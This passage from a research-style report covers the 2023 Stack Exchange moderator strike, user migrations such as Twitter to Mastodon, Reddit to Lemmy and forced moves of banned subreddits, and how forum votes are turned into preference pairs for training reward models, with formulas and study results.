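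Nobody seems to have published a count of deletions, closures or queue lengths for the whole network during the strike. Such a study looks feasible because participation varied by site. Researchers could compare sites where nearly every moderator went on strike with sites where few did, and check how many posts from June and July 2023 were later closed or deleted in each group. They would have to exclude AI answers or analyze them separately, since the policy of 29 May applied to every site, whether or not its moderators went on strike.

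### The missing data dump

Two days into the strike, a user noticed that the June data dump was missing. The company normally uploaded a new one to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, every quarter. According to *The data dump diversion* (2023), a recently laid-off database engineer who posts as AMtwo explained on 9 June why it was missing.

The company had stopped the uploads well before the strike. AMtwo later published part of a conversation from 28 March in which the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, asked for the upload to be switched off. AMtwo warned that users would notice and said the company should explain the decision first. The company laid AMtwo off in May and gave users no explanation until they asked. The timeline in Wu and colleagues dates the chief executive's push to shut down the dump to 7 June, but that is when users discovered the shutdown.

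The chief technology officer, Jody Bailey, said the aim was to stop companies that build large language models from misusing the data (DevClass, 2023). Contributors had published their posts under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use if users give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. The strikers added the dump's return to their demands, and the company restored the dump during the strike.

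The interruption probably mattered more for trust than for the data. Each data dump covers a site's whole history, so the restored version included every post an on-time June release would have contained, except those users had since deleted. Developers could still get posts through the API and the company's online query tool, although both were poor substitutes for a complete download.

### The August settlement

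Three elected strikers and three company representatives negotiated in a private chat server and announced an agreement on 2 August 2023. The organisers then polled the participants. Moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike, and the wider community voted 130 to 7. Charcoal agreed to restart SmokeDetector, and the call to strike ended on 7 August.

Under the new rules, moderators could remove a post that showed one strong sign of being AI-generated or several weaker ones. They would warn users for a first offence instead of suspending them. The list of signs stayed secret at the moderators' request, so that people could not learn to avoid them. *Reshaping platform governmentality* (Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues, 2026) treats these confidential signs and the revised procedures as a central result of the strike.

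The company also agreed to give moderators at least seven business days to comment on any binding network-wide policy. Its staff could no longer order moderators to act against users unless a public policy supported the order. The company promised to keep the data dumps available and planned a formal test of how well moderators could recognise AI text, since both sides had lacked that evidence in June.

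Stack Overflow's records cover several periods with different rules on AI text. Moderators removed it freely from December 2022, hardly at all from 29 May 2023, and under a stricter standard of evidence from August. A developer who uses deleted answers as examples of bad ones would mix these standards unless the data included dates.

The strike barely changed the number of moderators. The network had 538 in June and 541 when the negotiations ended, although many of them had done no moderating for two months.

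### Why they struck, and what followed

Wu and colleagues give the most detailed account of the volunteers' motives. They analysed 2,070 messages from 15 posts, including answers and comments, on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's site for discussing policy. They also analysed interviews with six users, six current or former moderators and two former employees.

They described the AI policy as the trigger for a strike that had been building for years. One former moderator thought that the same problem in 2015 would not have led to a strike, because people still trusted the company then. They often brought up the Cellio affair, and often complained that the company made decisions on its own. One example was a proposal to drop the reputation requirement for voting. Experienced members saw the requirement as a way to keep unreliable voters from ranking answers. The company gave newcomers votes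 in 2025.

After the settlement, some interviewees wrote less on Stack Exchange and more on their own websites. Others moved to Codidact or TopAnswers, two smaller question-and-answer sites. Some contributors helped distribute copies of the data dump over file-sharing networks so that the company could not make it unavailable.

The study cannot show how much the strike changed the network's text or votes. Wu and colleagues did not count deletions or compare sites. They chose posts that had attracted attention and recruited some interviewees through the strikers' chat server, which suits a study of motives but overrepresents committed people. The interviews began a year after the strike, and a few people's recollections of writing less cannot establish how much good material the network lost.

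Relations remained poor. In *How to fix Stack Overflow* (2024), one of the site's 27 elected moderators complained that the company kept announcing badly planned features while ignoring members' long-standing requests. heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* (2024) reported that in July 2024 the company moved the data dumps from the Internet Archive to its own servers and required downloaders to agree not to train a large language model on them. AMtwo called this a broken promise. A summary of the negotiations in June 2023 had promised free access for individual users but allowed "other terms" for companies, so the company had some grounds to dispute that charging or restricting AI developers broke the promise. It had a weaker defence against AMtwo's complaint that it switched off the old system before the new one was ready.

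Volunteers have since published their own copies of the dumps. In the notes to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025), they allege that the company began inserting watermarks or false data in the June 2025 release, though they had found none in the December release. If they are right, a conflict over access has changed the text in the dumps without any moderator leaving.

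Other contributors have left because of the moderators. A programmer's farewell post, *Bye Stack Overflow* (2026), blames volunteer "gatekeepers" who put the rules ahead of the people asking for help. The programmer did not object to most volunteers and thought that even the gatekeepers meant well. This conflict was among volunteers, so it was separate from the governance disputes that led to the strike.

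## Where people go when they leave, and how discussion changes there

People who move to another site after a dispute usually keep using the old one, and many return to it within a year. The fullest evidence comes from Twitter, where some users opened accounts on a rival, Mastodon, after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. The moves from Reddit to Lemmy and from Stack Exchange to Codidact resemble a moderators' walkout more closely, but researchers have measured them less thoroughly.

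In all three cases people chose to move, whereas other communities moved because a company banned them. People who choose to leave are usually unhappy with the site's owner and willing to start again elsewhere. A ban displaces every member, including those who had no complaint.

### From Twitter to Mastodon

Mastodon works much like Twitter, but it runs on thousands of independent servers, each with its own moderators and rules. Users on different servers can follow one another. *Flocking to Mastodon* (Bin Zia, He and colleagues, 2023) tracked 136,009 people who had given a Mastodon address in their tweets or Twitter profiles. By the time the researchers collected their tweets, 2.26% of these people had deleted or deactivated their Twitter accounts. As a group, they posted increasingly often on Mastodon during October and November 2022 without posting less on Twitter.

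People can stop using Twitter without deleting their accounts, so the share who left is probably higher than 2.26%. But some people in the sample had not moved because of Musk. About a fifth of the Mastodon accounts were older than his takeover, and 9% of the people had never posted on Mastodon.

*Exploring Platform Migration Patterns between Twitter and Mastodon* (Jeong, Sheth and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes permanent migration, in which someone gives up the old account, from attention migration, in which someone keeps both accounts but becomes inactive on one. The researchers followed 10,011 people for ten weeks. Activity on Mastodon peaked on 22 November and again on 20 December, then fell, and more people shifted their attention to Twitter than to Mastodon. The final decline covers only the two weeks around Christmas and New Year, so it is weak evidence of a lasting return to Twitter.

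Even at the height of the protest, most people who joined Mastodon kept using Twitter. *Straddling Two Platforms* (Peña-Fernández, Larrondo-Ureta and Morales-i-Gras, 2025) counted the tweets of about 2,000 people in the 30 days before and after they joined Mastodon. After joining, 99% still tweeted, and their average output fell only from 478 tweets to 452. But the researchers found these people through their Twitter profiles, so the sample could not include anyone who had already deleted their account.

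The longest of these studies, *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2024), followed academics for a year, using a public directory in which researchers from 50 disciplines had listed their Mastodon accounts. The number who posted on Mastodon fell by 68%, from 7,505 in November 2022 to 2,398 in October 2023. The study could also trace 3,131 of the academics on Twitter, and 80% of those had tweeted after 1 November 2023. Only 7% had locked or abandoned their Twitter accounts and stayed active on Mastodon for more than seven months.

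These academics had organised their move together and wanted it to work, so a less coordinated group would probably have done worse. The 80% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers could not retrieve deleted Twitter accounts and counted a single late tweet as activity. People can also leave without deleting their accounts. One academic announced a departure in a last tweet but kept the account as a placeholder to prevent misuse.

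### What pulls people back

Peña-Fernández and colleagues explain the incomplete move with a model borrowed from the study of human migration. Dissatisfaction pushes people away from a site and a better alternative attracts them, but "moorings" such as habits and existing contacts keep them there.

Contacts were hard to rebuild after a move from Twitter to Mastodon. Bin Zia and colleagues found that, on average, only 6% of the accounts a mover followed on Twitter also moved. *Drivers of social influence in the Twitter migration to Mastodon* (2023) found that roughly 30% of the Twitter links among about 75,000 movers reappeared on Mastodon.

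Wang and colleagues modeled the rate at which academics on Mastodon became inactive. The rate was 11% higher for each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of their Twitter follower count, and 16% lower on servers devoted to a topic than on general ones. Among information-security researchers, most of whom were on a single server, 41% remained active for almost the whole year, compared with about a quarter of all the academics.

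This may be encouraging for a subreddit or question-and-answer site whose members want to move, since they already share a topic. But the results are correlations, and security researchers are probably more comfortable than most people with choosing a server and setting up an account.

### Lemmy, Codidact and a Spanish encyclopedia

Lemmy has communities like Reddit's but runs on independent servers, as Mastodon does. Waltenberger and colleagues report that it grew from 1,385 active users to about 69,000 between June and July 2023, as Reddit's moderators protested and the third-party apps closed. The number fell to around 32,000 over the following months before it began to rise again. Even Lemmy's peak was less than 0.1 per cent of the 73 million daily users Reddit had at the time.

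Counts for networks of this kind are rough because nobody has a complete list of servers. In February 2026, *Growth of the Fediverse (20260222)*, a weekly tally by a user, recorded a jump of more than 10% in Lemmy's active users. It attributed the jump to a recent update to the tracking software, which had found servers it previously missed.

Talk about leaving is an even worse measure. Voat, a site similar to Reddit, attracted Reddit users after earlier disputes and bans. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), a study of discussions on Voat, separates explicit talk of moving from general complaints about censorship and policy, because a post that mentions an alternative site does not show that anyone went there. Earlier research cited by Waltenberger and colleagues describes many of the Reddit users who tried alternatives in 2015 as "tourists" or "dual citizens".

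Some contributors took years to move from Stack Exchange to Codidact, a site run by a non-profit organisation. Wu and colleagues trace the move to the dismissal of Monica Cellio in 2019, after which some contributors began using both sites. Some left Stack Exchange completely only during the 2023 strike. They added "moved to Codidact" to their usernames and recommended the site in discussions of the company's conduct. A researcher counting departures in the weeks after Cellio's dismissal would have recorded these people as having stayed.

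Others decided against moving. One long-term user called Codidact "quite small" and said that people wrote formal, carefully organised answers only on Stack Exchange. TopAnswers, which also took in some Stack Exchange contributors, is even smaller. Codidact depends on volunteers to build its software, and one of them said they had struggled to finish a task because the team was spread across time zones. Another interviewee who had helped set up a new site concluded that "communities don't migrate. Communities fragment." These recollections from a few committed people help explain how a move can stall, but they can't show how many contributors moved.

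Volunteers who leave have an advantage if they can take the existing text with them. In February 2002 many contributors left the Spanish Wikipedia because they feared it would carry advertising. Wikipedia's free licence allowed them to copy its articles to a new encyclopedia, Enciclopedia Libre, which the University of Seville hosted. The new site grew faster at first, but the Spanish Wikipedia overtook it within about three years. A dataset that included both sites would have contained two copies of many early articles, edited separately after the split.

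### The same people write differently elsewhere

A departure can change the record even if the same people keep writing, because they write about different things in a new place. Bin Zia and colleagues compared what each person who moved from Twitter to Mastodon posted on the two sites in October and November 2022. Only 1.5% of a typical mover's Mastodon posts were identical to one of their tweets, and about 17% were similar. The movers' popular hashtags on Twitter covered music, politics and celebrities, while those on Mastodon were mostly about Mastodon and the migration.

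Early discussion on Lemmy was somewhat similar. *User Sentiments and Dynamics in the Decentralized Web* applied an automated sentiment test to 48,272 comments from before and after the influx from Reddit, and found them mostly positive about Lemmy and critical of Reddit. Text collected from either site in its first busy weeks would therefore include an unusually large amount of writing about social media companies. This probably fades once the newcomers settle in, as Bin Zia and colleagues expected on Mastodon.

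The movers were also more polite on Mastodon. Bin Zia and colleagues scored the posts with Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. It rated 5.5% of the tweets as toxic and 2.8% of the Mastodon posts. A different mix of people cannot easily explain this gap, since the same group wrote both sets of posts. Mastodon's rules and culture may have calmed them, but so may the subject matter, because people tend to argue more fiercely about an election than about how to choose a server.

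Groups were more loosely connected on Mastodon than on Twitter. Peña-Fernández and colleagues mapped who followed whom among people who joined Mastodon after October 2022. These users averaged 15 connections within the sample on Twitter and 9 on Mastodon. An algorithm that looks for closely connected users found 278 clusters on Twitter and 1,141 on Mastodon. If a subreddit's members scattered in the same way, each post would presumably reach fewer knowledgeable readers who could vote on it or correct it, though the study did not measure votes or corrections.

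### Communities that Reddit banned

Forced migrations are easier to study because they have a definite date and nearly everyone has to stop posting in the old community at once. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examined two subreddits that moved to their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a misogynistic community of men who blamed their looks for their lack of relationships, in November 2017. In February 2020, it removed some moderators of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and stopped most members from posting there.

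The researchers collected posts and comments for 120 days before and after each date:

| | People who posted | Posts and comments |
|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald, before | 80,002 | 2,954,705 |
| thedonald.win, after | 38,510 | 2,670,797 |
| r/Incels, before | 18,088 | 358,053 |
| incels.co, after | 2,270 | 410,903 |

To estimate the immediate effect, they fitted a straight line to daily activity and allowed both its height and its slope to change on the date of the intervention:

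y = α₀ + β₀t + αi + βit

In this equation, y is the day's activity, t is the number of days since the intervention, and i is 0 before the intervention and 1 after it. This makes α the sudden jump and β the change in trend. The analysis leaves out the 15 days on either side of the intervention, when activity was erratic. Daily posts dropped by 55% of their earlier average in the Trump community and by 73% in the Incels community.

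These percentages measure the drop in activity at the moment of the move, not how much text the new sites went on to produce. For the Incels, they measure it against a subreddit that had been growing. Activity then rose on both new sites, although much of the rise on thedonald.win followed the killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Over the full 120 days, the Trump community wrote only about 10% less than before, and the Incels wrote 15% more. These totals are approximate because a few days had faulty data collection or heavy spam. The number of authors changed much more, halving in the Trump community and falling by 87% among the Incels. Someone who trained a model on incels.co would have had as much text as before, but from about an eighth as many people.

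The people who moved had already been unusually active. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 users of thedonald.win and 286 of incels.co to identical usernames on Reddit. Before the move, the matched Trump supporters had written an average of 127 posts each, compared with 37 for all members of the subreddit. After the move, a typical matched user wrote about 43% less. The most active quarter cut back most, while the least active quarter roughly doubled their output. Some of this would have happened anyway, because people tend to return to normal after an unusually busy or quiet period.

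Toxicity rose among the Trump supporters but did not change significantly among the Incels. The researchers looked at posts that mentioned each group's favourite targets, such as Democrats for the Trump supporters and women for the Incels. Among the Trump supporters, the toxic share of these posts jumped by 0.9 percentage points, or 42% of its earlier average. It then fell by about 0.006 points a day, so by the model's figures most of the increase had gone after 120 days. The matched users' toxicity, however, did not decline significantly, and it was about 32% higher after the move than before. They also wrote "we" more often, which the researchers treat as a sign of stronger identification with the group.

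The community rules on both new sites were much the same as on Reddit, so a change in written rules is unlikely to be the cause. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that the Trump supporters became more toxic because Reddit's own moderation no longer restrained them.

The site a banned community moves to may also contain a lot of old material. Lemmygrad, a Marxist-Leninist server running Lemmy, took in members of left-wing subreddits that Reddit had restricted or banned. *Exploring Left-Wing Extremism on the Decentralized Web* (2025) collected 91,271 posts from Lemmygrad and found that the community with the most posts was an archive of a banned subreddit. So a count of posts on such a server partly measures how much its members copied from Reddit.

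### What happened to those who stayed on Reddit

On 29 June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits for promoting hate. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) studied 16,828 people who had commented at least once a month in one of the 15 most popular of these. It compared their comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before the ban and the seven months after it. Of those who had also commented elsewhere before the ban, 15.6% did not comment again in the seven months after it. About 10% of regulars from r/ChapoTrapHouse, a left-wing forum, stopped commenting, compared with 32% of those from r/GenderCritical. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average, but about 5% of users became more than 70% more toxic.

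The 2024 study had no comparison group, so it could not separate the effects of the ban from changes across Reddit. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) added one, made up of 16,937 regular users of r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics. About 1.8% of the comparison users also stopped commenting, which suggests that the ban caused around 14 percentage points of the 15.6% departure rate. With the comparison group included, the estimated fall in toxicity shrank from 6.6% to 4.1%. The users who became much more toxic generally did not comment more or attract more attention, so they had limited influence on the site as a whole.

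Some people whose accounts went silent may have opened new ones instead of leaving Reddit. If so, the true share who left is lower than 15.6%.

### Why bans are a poor guide to departing moderators

Whether people leave a large site by choice or are forced off it, a group too small to matter there can transform a small site, and this should also be true of moderators who leave. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) compares r/funny, where more than 250,000 people post or comment in an average month, with Voat's equivalent, which had about 43,000 users in its entire seven years. In the summer of 2023, Lemmy grew fiftyfold, while Waltenberger and colleagues could not detect any loss of users in ten of Reddit's largest subreddits.

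However, bans and moderator departures may well have opposite effects on the old site. In 14 of the 15 banned subreddits, the users who left Reddit had been more toxic than those who stayed, so their absence alone would have made the remaining discussion more civil. When moderators leave, the users who write toxic comments are still there, and fewer of their comments are removed.

Members also have much less reason to follow a moderator who resigns than they had to leave r/The_Donald. Its moderators had set up thedonald.win months in advance and advertised it at the top of the subreddit, so it was the obvious place to continue once Reddit stopped most members from posting. If a moderator resigns and moves to Lemmy, the subreddit usually stays open under someone else. The members can carry on as before, and the moderator can still visit, much as the academics kept tweeting after they joined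 Mastodon. The most likely result is a small group of committed people on the new site and a nearly full-sized community on the old one, with fewer or less experienced moderators.

There is also little reason to expect departing moderators to become more toxic. The Trump supporters had left a company that restrained them, but many of the contributors who left Stack Exchange for Codidact were angry that Stack Exchange had stopped them from removing bad answers. They might run a stricter site than the one they left. A toxicity score would be a poor measure of their success, because a classifier trained to detect insults would rate a polite answer as harmless even if its code was wrong.

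## How votes become preference pairs and reward models

Developers make preference pairs from a forum by taking two replies to the same post and marking the one with more votes as better. Researchers disagree about which pairs to keep and how much a lead in votes should count. Their choices affect how easily a change in who votes could alter a reward model trained on the pairs.

### The loss function

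Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model's scores contradict the label and small when they agree with it. For one pair, the usual loss is:

L = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the post, y₊ is the reply marked as better, and y₋ is the other reply. The reward model's score for a reply y to the post x is r(x, y). The logistic function σ converts the gap between the two scores into the model's estimate of the probability that people prefer y₊, and log is the natural logarithm. The assumption that this probability depends only on the gap is called the Bradley–Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952.

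If the model gives both replies the same score, the estimated probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the better reply leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13, but if it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Each training step pushes the gap wider with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.12 when the better reply leads by 2 and 0.88 when it trails by 2, so the pairs the model gets wrong have the most effect on training.

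Askell, Bai and colleagues used this loss on forum votes in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still uses it. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), stresses that only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 points to every reply's score would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Researchers test a reward model by checking how often it gives the better reply a higher score in pairs it was not trained on.

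The vote counts do not appear in the formula. A lead of 101 votes to 9 produces the same label as a lead of 15 to 14.

### Anthropic's recipe of 2021

Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, gave each Stack Exchange answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number. They added 1 if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer, and assigned −1 if the vote total was negative. They then sampled pairs of differently scored answers to the same question, which produced 5.8 million training pairs.

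Each extra point on this scale takes about twice as many upvotes. Answers with anything from 11 to 21 upvotes all score 4, so two of them cannot form a pair unless the asker accepted one. But an answer with one upvote scores 1, and an answer with none scores 0. Many small leads among popular answers therefore produce no pair, while a single vote can decide the label between answers that hardly anyone has voted on.

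For Reddit, they compared comments in the same thread by upvotes alone and obtained 1.1 million pairs. They left out deleted comments and bots, and used only a hand-picked list of subreddits they believed had the best data. The list included r/AskHistorians, r/DIY and r/malefashionadvice. In 2023 r/DIY loosened its rules and Reddit took over r/malefashionadvice, so a developer who applied the same list to newer data could no longer assume the same quality.

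Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. The restored text was marked as better, so these labels reflect editors' decisions rather than votes.

Anthropic's researchers added a stage of training on the pairs before training the model on a much smaller set of purpose-made comparisons. With only 500 of those comparisons, the extra stage clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With 5,000, it helped less. The researchers also found that what models learned transferred better when they only had to tell good replies from bad ones than when they learned the forum's ranking. They suspected that a model often has to "unlearn" the ranking later. If so, the later training may remove some of the forum's tastes.

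### Correcting for early replies

To offset the head start that early comments get, researchers at Stanford used timestamps when they built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (2023), which contains 385,563 comparisons from 18 subreddits. They kept a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the newer one, since it must have overtaken its rival despite having less time. (One line of the dataset's documentation gives the rule the wrong way round, but the explanation and the data fields make the intention clear.)

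The rule would help with the quick jokes that Gilbert described on AskHistorians. If a joke stays ahead of a historian's later answer, the pair never enters the dataset, and if the answer overtakes the joke, the pair enters with the answer marked as better. But the rule still lets through a late joke that outscores an earlier answer, and it excludes every case in which the first answer was the best.

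It cannot correct for herding either. Reddit shows scores publicly, and the Stanford documentation cites evidence that a high score attracts more upvotes. The documentation also warns that the preferred comment is not necessarily more accurate.

The researchers required each post to have a score of at least 10 and each comment at least 2. They excluded comments by moderators, the post's author, and users who had deleted their accounts. The dataset therefore omits moderators' answers, even when they are among a subreddit's best. Applying the same rule to Reddit today would also exclude everything written by volunteers who deleted their accounts in protest. The original dataset avoids this problem because the researchers published it before the summer 2023 blackout, using posts from before that year.

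A language model trained on all 18 subreddits picked the preferred comment in 72% to 73% of new pairs. Its accuracy within individual subreddits ranged from 65% to 80%. According to the documentation, a model trained on one subreddit does poorly on an unrelated one. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds data from Stack Exchange and has between 1 million and 10 million rows.

### How much should a lead count?

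The standard loss treats a narrow win like a landslide, so some researchers have put the vote counts back in. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, gathered 905,000 Stack Exchange posts. They required each post to have at least one pair of answers in which the leader had 30% more upvotes. They replaced the logistic loss with:

L = max(0, λ − (r₊ − r₋)), where λ = log₁₀(v₊ / v₋)

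The model's scores for the better and worse answers are r₊ and r₋, and the answers' vote counts are v₊ and v₋. When the better answer's score leads by at least the margin λ, the loss is zero and the pair does not change the model.

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, instead convert the votes into a target probability:

p = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The votes for the two replies are v₁ and v₂. The constant c, set to 1, gives each reply one imaginary vote, so a result based on very few votes stays closer to 50%. If d is the gap r₁ − r₂, the loss becomes −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). It is lowest when σ(d) = p, so the best gap is log(p / (1 − p)). The standard loss corresponds to p = 1, where widening the gap always lowers the loss.

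One of their examples comes from a cooking thread in which someone asks whether other bakers also cut the sugar in recipes. A comment explaining how sugar balances rich ingredients scored 101, while three comments from people who like less sugar scored 15, 14 and 9. The table applies both methods to four of the possible pairs.

| Scores | Standard label | Margin λ (Rosset and colleagues) | Target p (Cho and colleagues) | Best gap for that target |
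|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 and 9 | first is better | 1.05 | 0.91 | 2.32 |
| 101 and 15 | first is better | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.85 |
| 14 and 9 | first is better | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 15 and 14 | first is better | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

For the pair with 101 and 15, the vote ratio is 6.73 and its base-10 logarithm is 0.83. The target probability is (101 + 1) / (101 + 15 + 2) = 0.86. If a reward model currently scores the first comment 1 point higher, the gap already exceeds the 0.83 required by the margin recipe, so training with that recipe doesn't change it. The target recipe calls for a gap of 1.85, so training widens it. For the pair with 15 and 14, a gap of 1 again satisfies the margin recipe, but the target recipe narrows it almost to zero because it is too large for such a close vote.

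Cho and colleagues tested their method on the Stanford data, mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers with those it gave before preference training, and the win rates were adjusted for length. On questions like those in the Reddit data, LLaMA 7B won 28% of comparisons after ordinary DPO and 41% after the vote-weighted version. Both figures are below 50%, so by this measure training on the Reddit votes made the model worse, though less so with the weighting. For a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, the two versions performed almost equally, winning 51.8% and 52.1% of comparisons.

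The target probability is also less meaningful than it looks, because the formula treats each vote as a choice between the two comments, but Reddit users vote on each comment separately. The Stanford scores are net totals, so a score of 11 could come from ten upvotes and no downvotes or from 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes. In another of Cho and colleagues' examples, a reply that mostly told the reader what to google scored 21, while one that explained the answer scored 9. Weighting by votes reduces the effect of that mistake, but the model is still trained to prefer the first reply.

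Rosset and colleagues found a more serious weakness. They asked people to judge which AI-written answers to 500 difficult research questions were better. A reward model trained only on upvotes matched these judgments 38.3% of the time, worse than guessing. Agreement rose to 66.8% after they added several kinds of artificial pairs to the training data, such as a sound answer paired with one containing deliberate errors. The upvote model was at a disadvantage because it was trained on human answers and tested on AI answers. Still, the result shows that votes on one kind of text can be a poor guide to the quality of another.

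The researchers partly blamed the lack of irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange. When they added answers from other questions, the model became much better at picking the top-voted answer from a list that included such answers. Irrelevant answers are probably scarce partly because moderators and experienced users remove them. A model trained only on data from a well-moderated site may therefore never learn to reject the kinds of answers that volunteers delete.

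### WorldPM and 15 million pairs

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, is the largest published experiment with forum votes. The researchers collected votes from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. For each post, they randomly picked two replies with different net votes and marked the higher one as better, however small the difference.

*WorldPM* counted an asker's acceptance as one extra upvote. The 2021 recipe from Askell and colleagues had made it worth roughly a doubling of the votes, and the difference can change which answer is labeled as preferred. Suppose the asker accepted an answer with 11 upvotes, and another answer has 21. The accepted answer wins by 5 points to 4 under the 2021 recipe but loses by 12 to 21 under the *WorldPM* recipe.

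The team first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the model chose the better response, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Source of votes | Preferences of chatbot users | Questions with checkable answers | RewardBench (chat, reasoning and safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
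| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |

Votes on mathematics answers were about as useful as votes from the whole network for judging general conversation. This makes it more plausible that one community's biases could spread to other subjects.

To clean the data, the researchers then kept only pairs in which another reward model agreed with the vote. This raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 for Quora but only from 84.4 to 84.9 for Stack Exchange. Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to Stack Exchange's stricter quality control. That would support the idea that moderation makes votes more reliable, but the sites also differ in subject, voters and voting rules, and the experiment did not separate these causes.

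They chose Stack Exchange for the main experiment and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs. The results were very different across three kinds of test.

The adversarial tests contained responses that looked good but included planted errors, strayed from the question or left something out. Models of every size improved steadily as the number of pairs grew.

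The objective tests covered programming, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions, areas where researchers can check the answers. With more data, the largest model improved on all six tests, while the smallest improved on none. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones.

The subjective tests used preferences from chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4. In these tests, more votes did not help at any size, and the loss sometimes rose.

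Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that style explains part of this failure. Early in training, the model correctly judged 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data it relied less on length, while many chatbot users and AI judges still favoured long responses. After the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but more training data still did not improve the results. They leave the reason open. Votes on technical answers may simply contain little information about what people like in a conversation.

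*WorldPM* also found no consistent advantage in training on pairs with wide vote leads. The team grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes and trained a model on each group. In predicting chatbot users' preferences, the model trained on pairs separated by one or two votes scored 63.1%, and the one trained on pairs separated by 11 or more scored 62.5%. The model trained on the closer pairs did worse on RewardBench (79.9% against 85.2%) but better on another general test (75.2% against 71.1%). The Stanford researchers, by contrast, got better results on cooking questions from Reddit when they used only pairs in which one comment had at least twice the other's score. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because the studies used different sites and one measured differences in votes while the other measured ratios. But if a developer follows *WorldPM* and keeps the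 close pairs, many labels will depend on one or two voters.

Reward models trained on votes can also serve as a starting point for other reward models. The Qwen team further trained its largest vote-based reward model on the company's own preference data, then used the result to train a language model. That language model scored between 1.1 and 7.9 points higher on five internal tests than one trained using a reward model that had not started from votes.

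### Vote-based training in 2026

Many developers now get preference labels from other language models, but researchers still use votes, often where good writing is hard to define. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) built a writing assistant for people who reply to posts on r/SuicideWatch, a support forum for people in crisis. They marked the top 2% of comments by score as better and the bottom 15% as worse, and required the scores in a pair to differ by at least 15 points. They also paired highly voted comments with replies from their own model and marked the model's replies as worse. More than 310,000 comments yielded 4,390 pairs.

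They justify using votes on such a sensitive subject partly by citing the subreddit's strong moderation. If its moderators left, that justification would weaken, but the thresholds would still produce pairs because they depend only on scores.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to replace votes with written criteria. Its dataset covers 2.8 million texts, including answers on Stack Overflow and jokes and stories on Reddit. The researchers compared models trained directly on people's choices with models that could use only computer-checkable measures and written criteria. In creative writing, humour and peer review, the measures and criteria captured only 61% to 85% of what the models trained directly on choices could predict. The shortfall was largest for community votes and tended to grow with the number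 of people judging. The researchers do not claim to have proved that unspoken knowledge explains the shortfall. Still, their result suggests that a developer who lost a community's experienced voters could not fully replace them with written criteria.

Votes also help grade finished models. *LitBench* (2025) collected pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, where users write stories based on suggested plots and vote on them. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models' stories with a model that predicts which of two stories would get more upvotes. A change in a subreddit's voters could therefore affect how researchers judge a model as well as the data they train it on.

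How much one community affects the data depends on how pairs are sampled. The dataset for *PrefPalette* (2025) takes 10,000 pairs from each of 680 subreddits, so even a complete change in one subreddit would affect about 0.15% of the pairs. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses every pair of Stack Exchange answers with different scores. A question with two answers gives one pair, while a question with ten can give 45, so busy threads count for far more. *VASTU* (2026) compares models trained on all 15 of its communities with models trained on a single community.

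### Voters, dates and removed replies

None of these recipes records who voted. A score of 15 could come from 15 specialists or 15 newcomers, and the pair would look the same. The only voter a developer can sometimes identify is the person who accepted an answer. Askell and colleagues add that choice to the total, as does the *WorldPM* team. Votes that people cast directly on chatbots have a similar gap. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena dataset, a large collection of such votes, does not identify voters and that one person may have voted many times.

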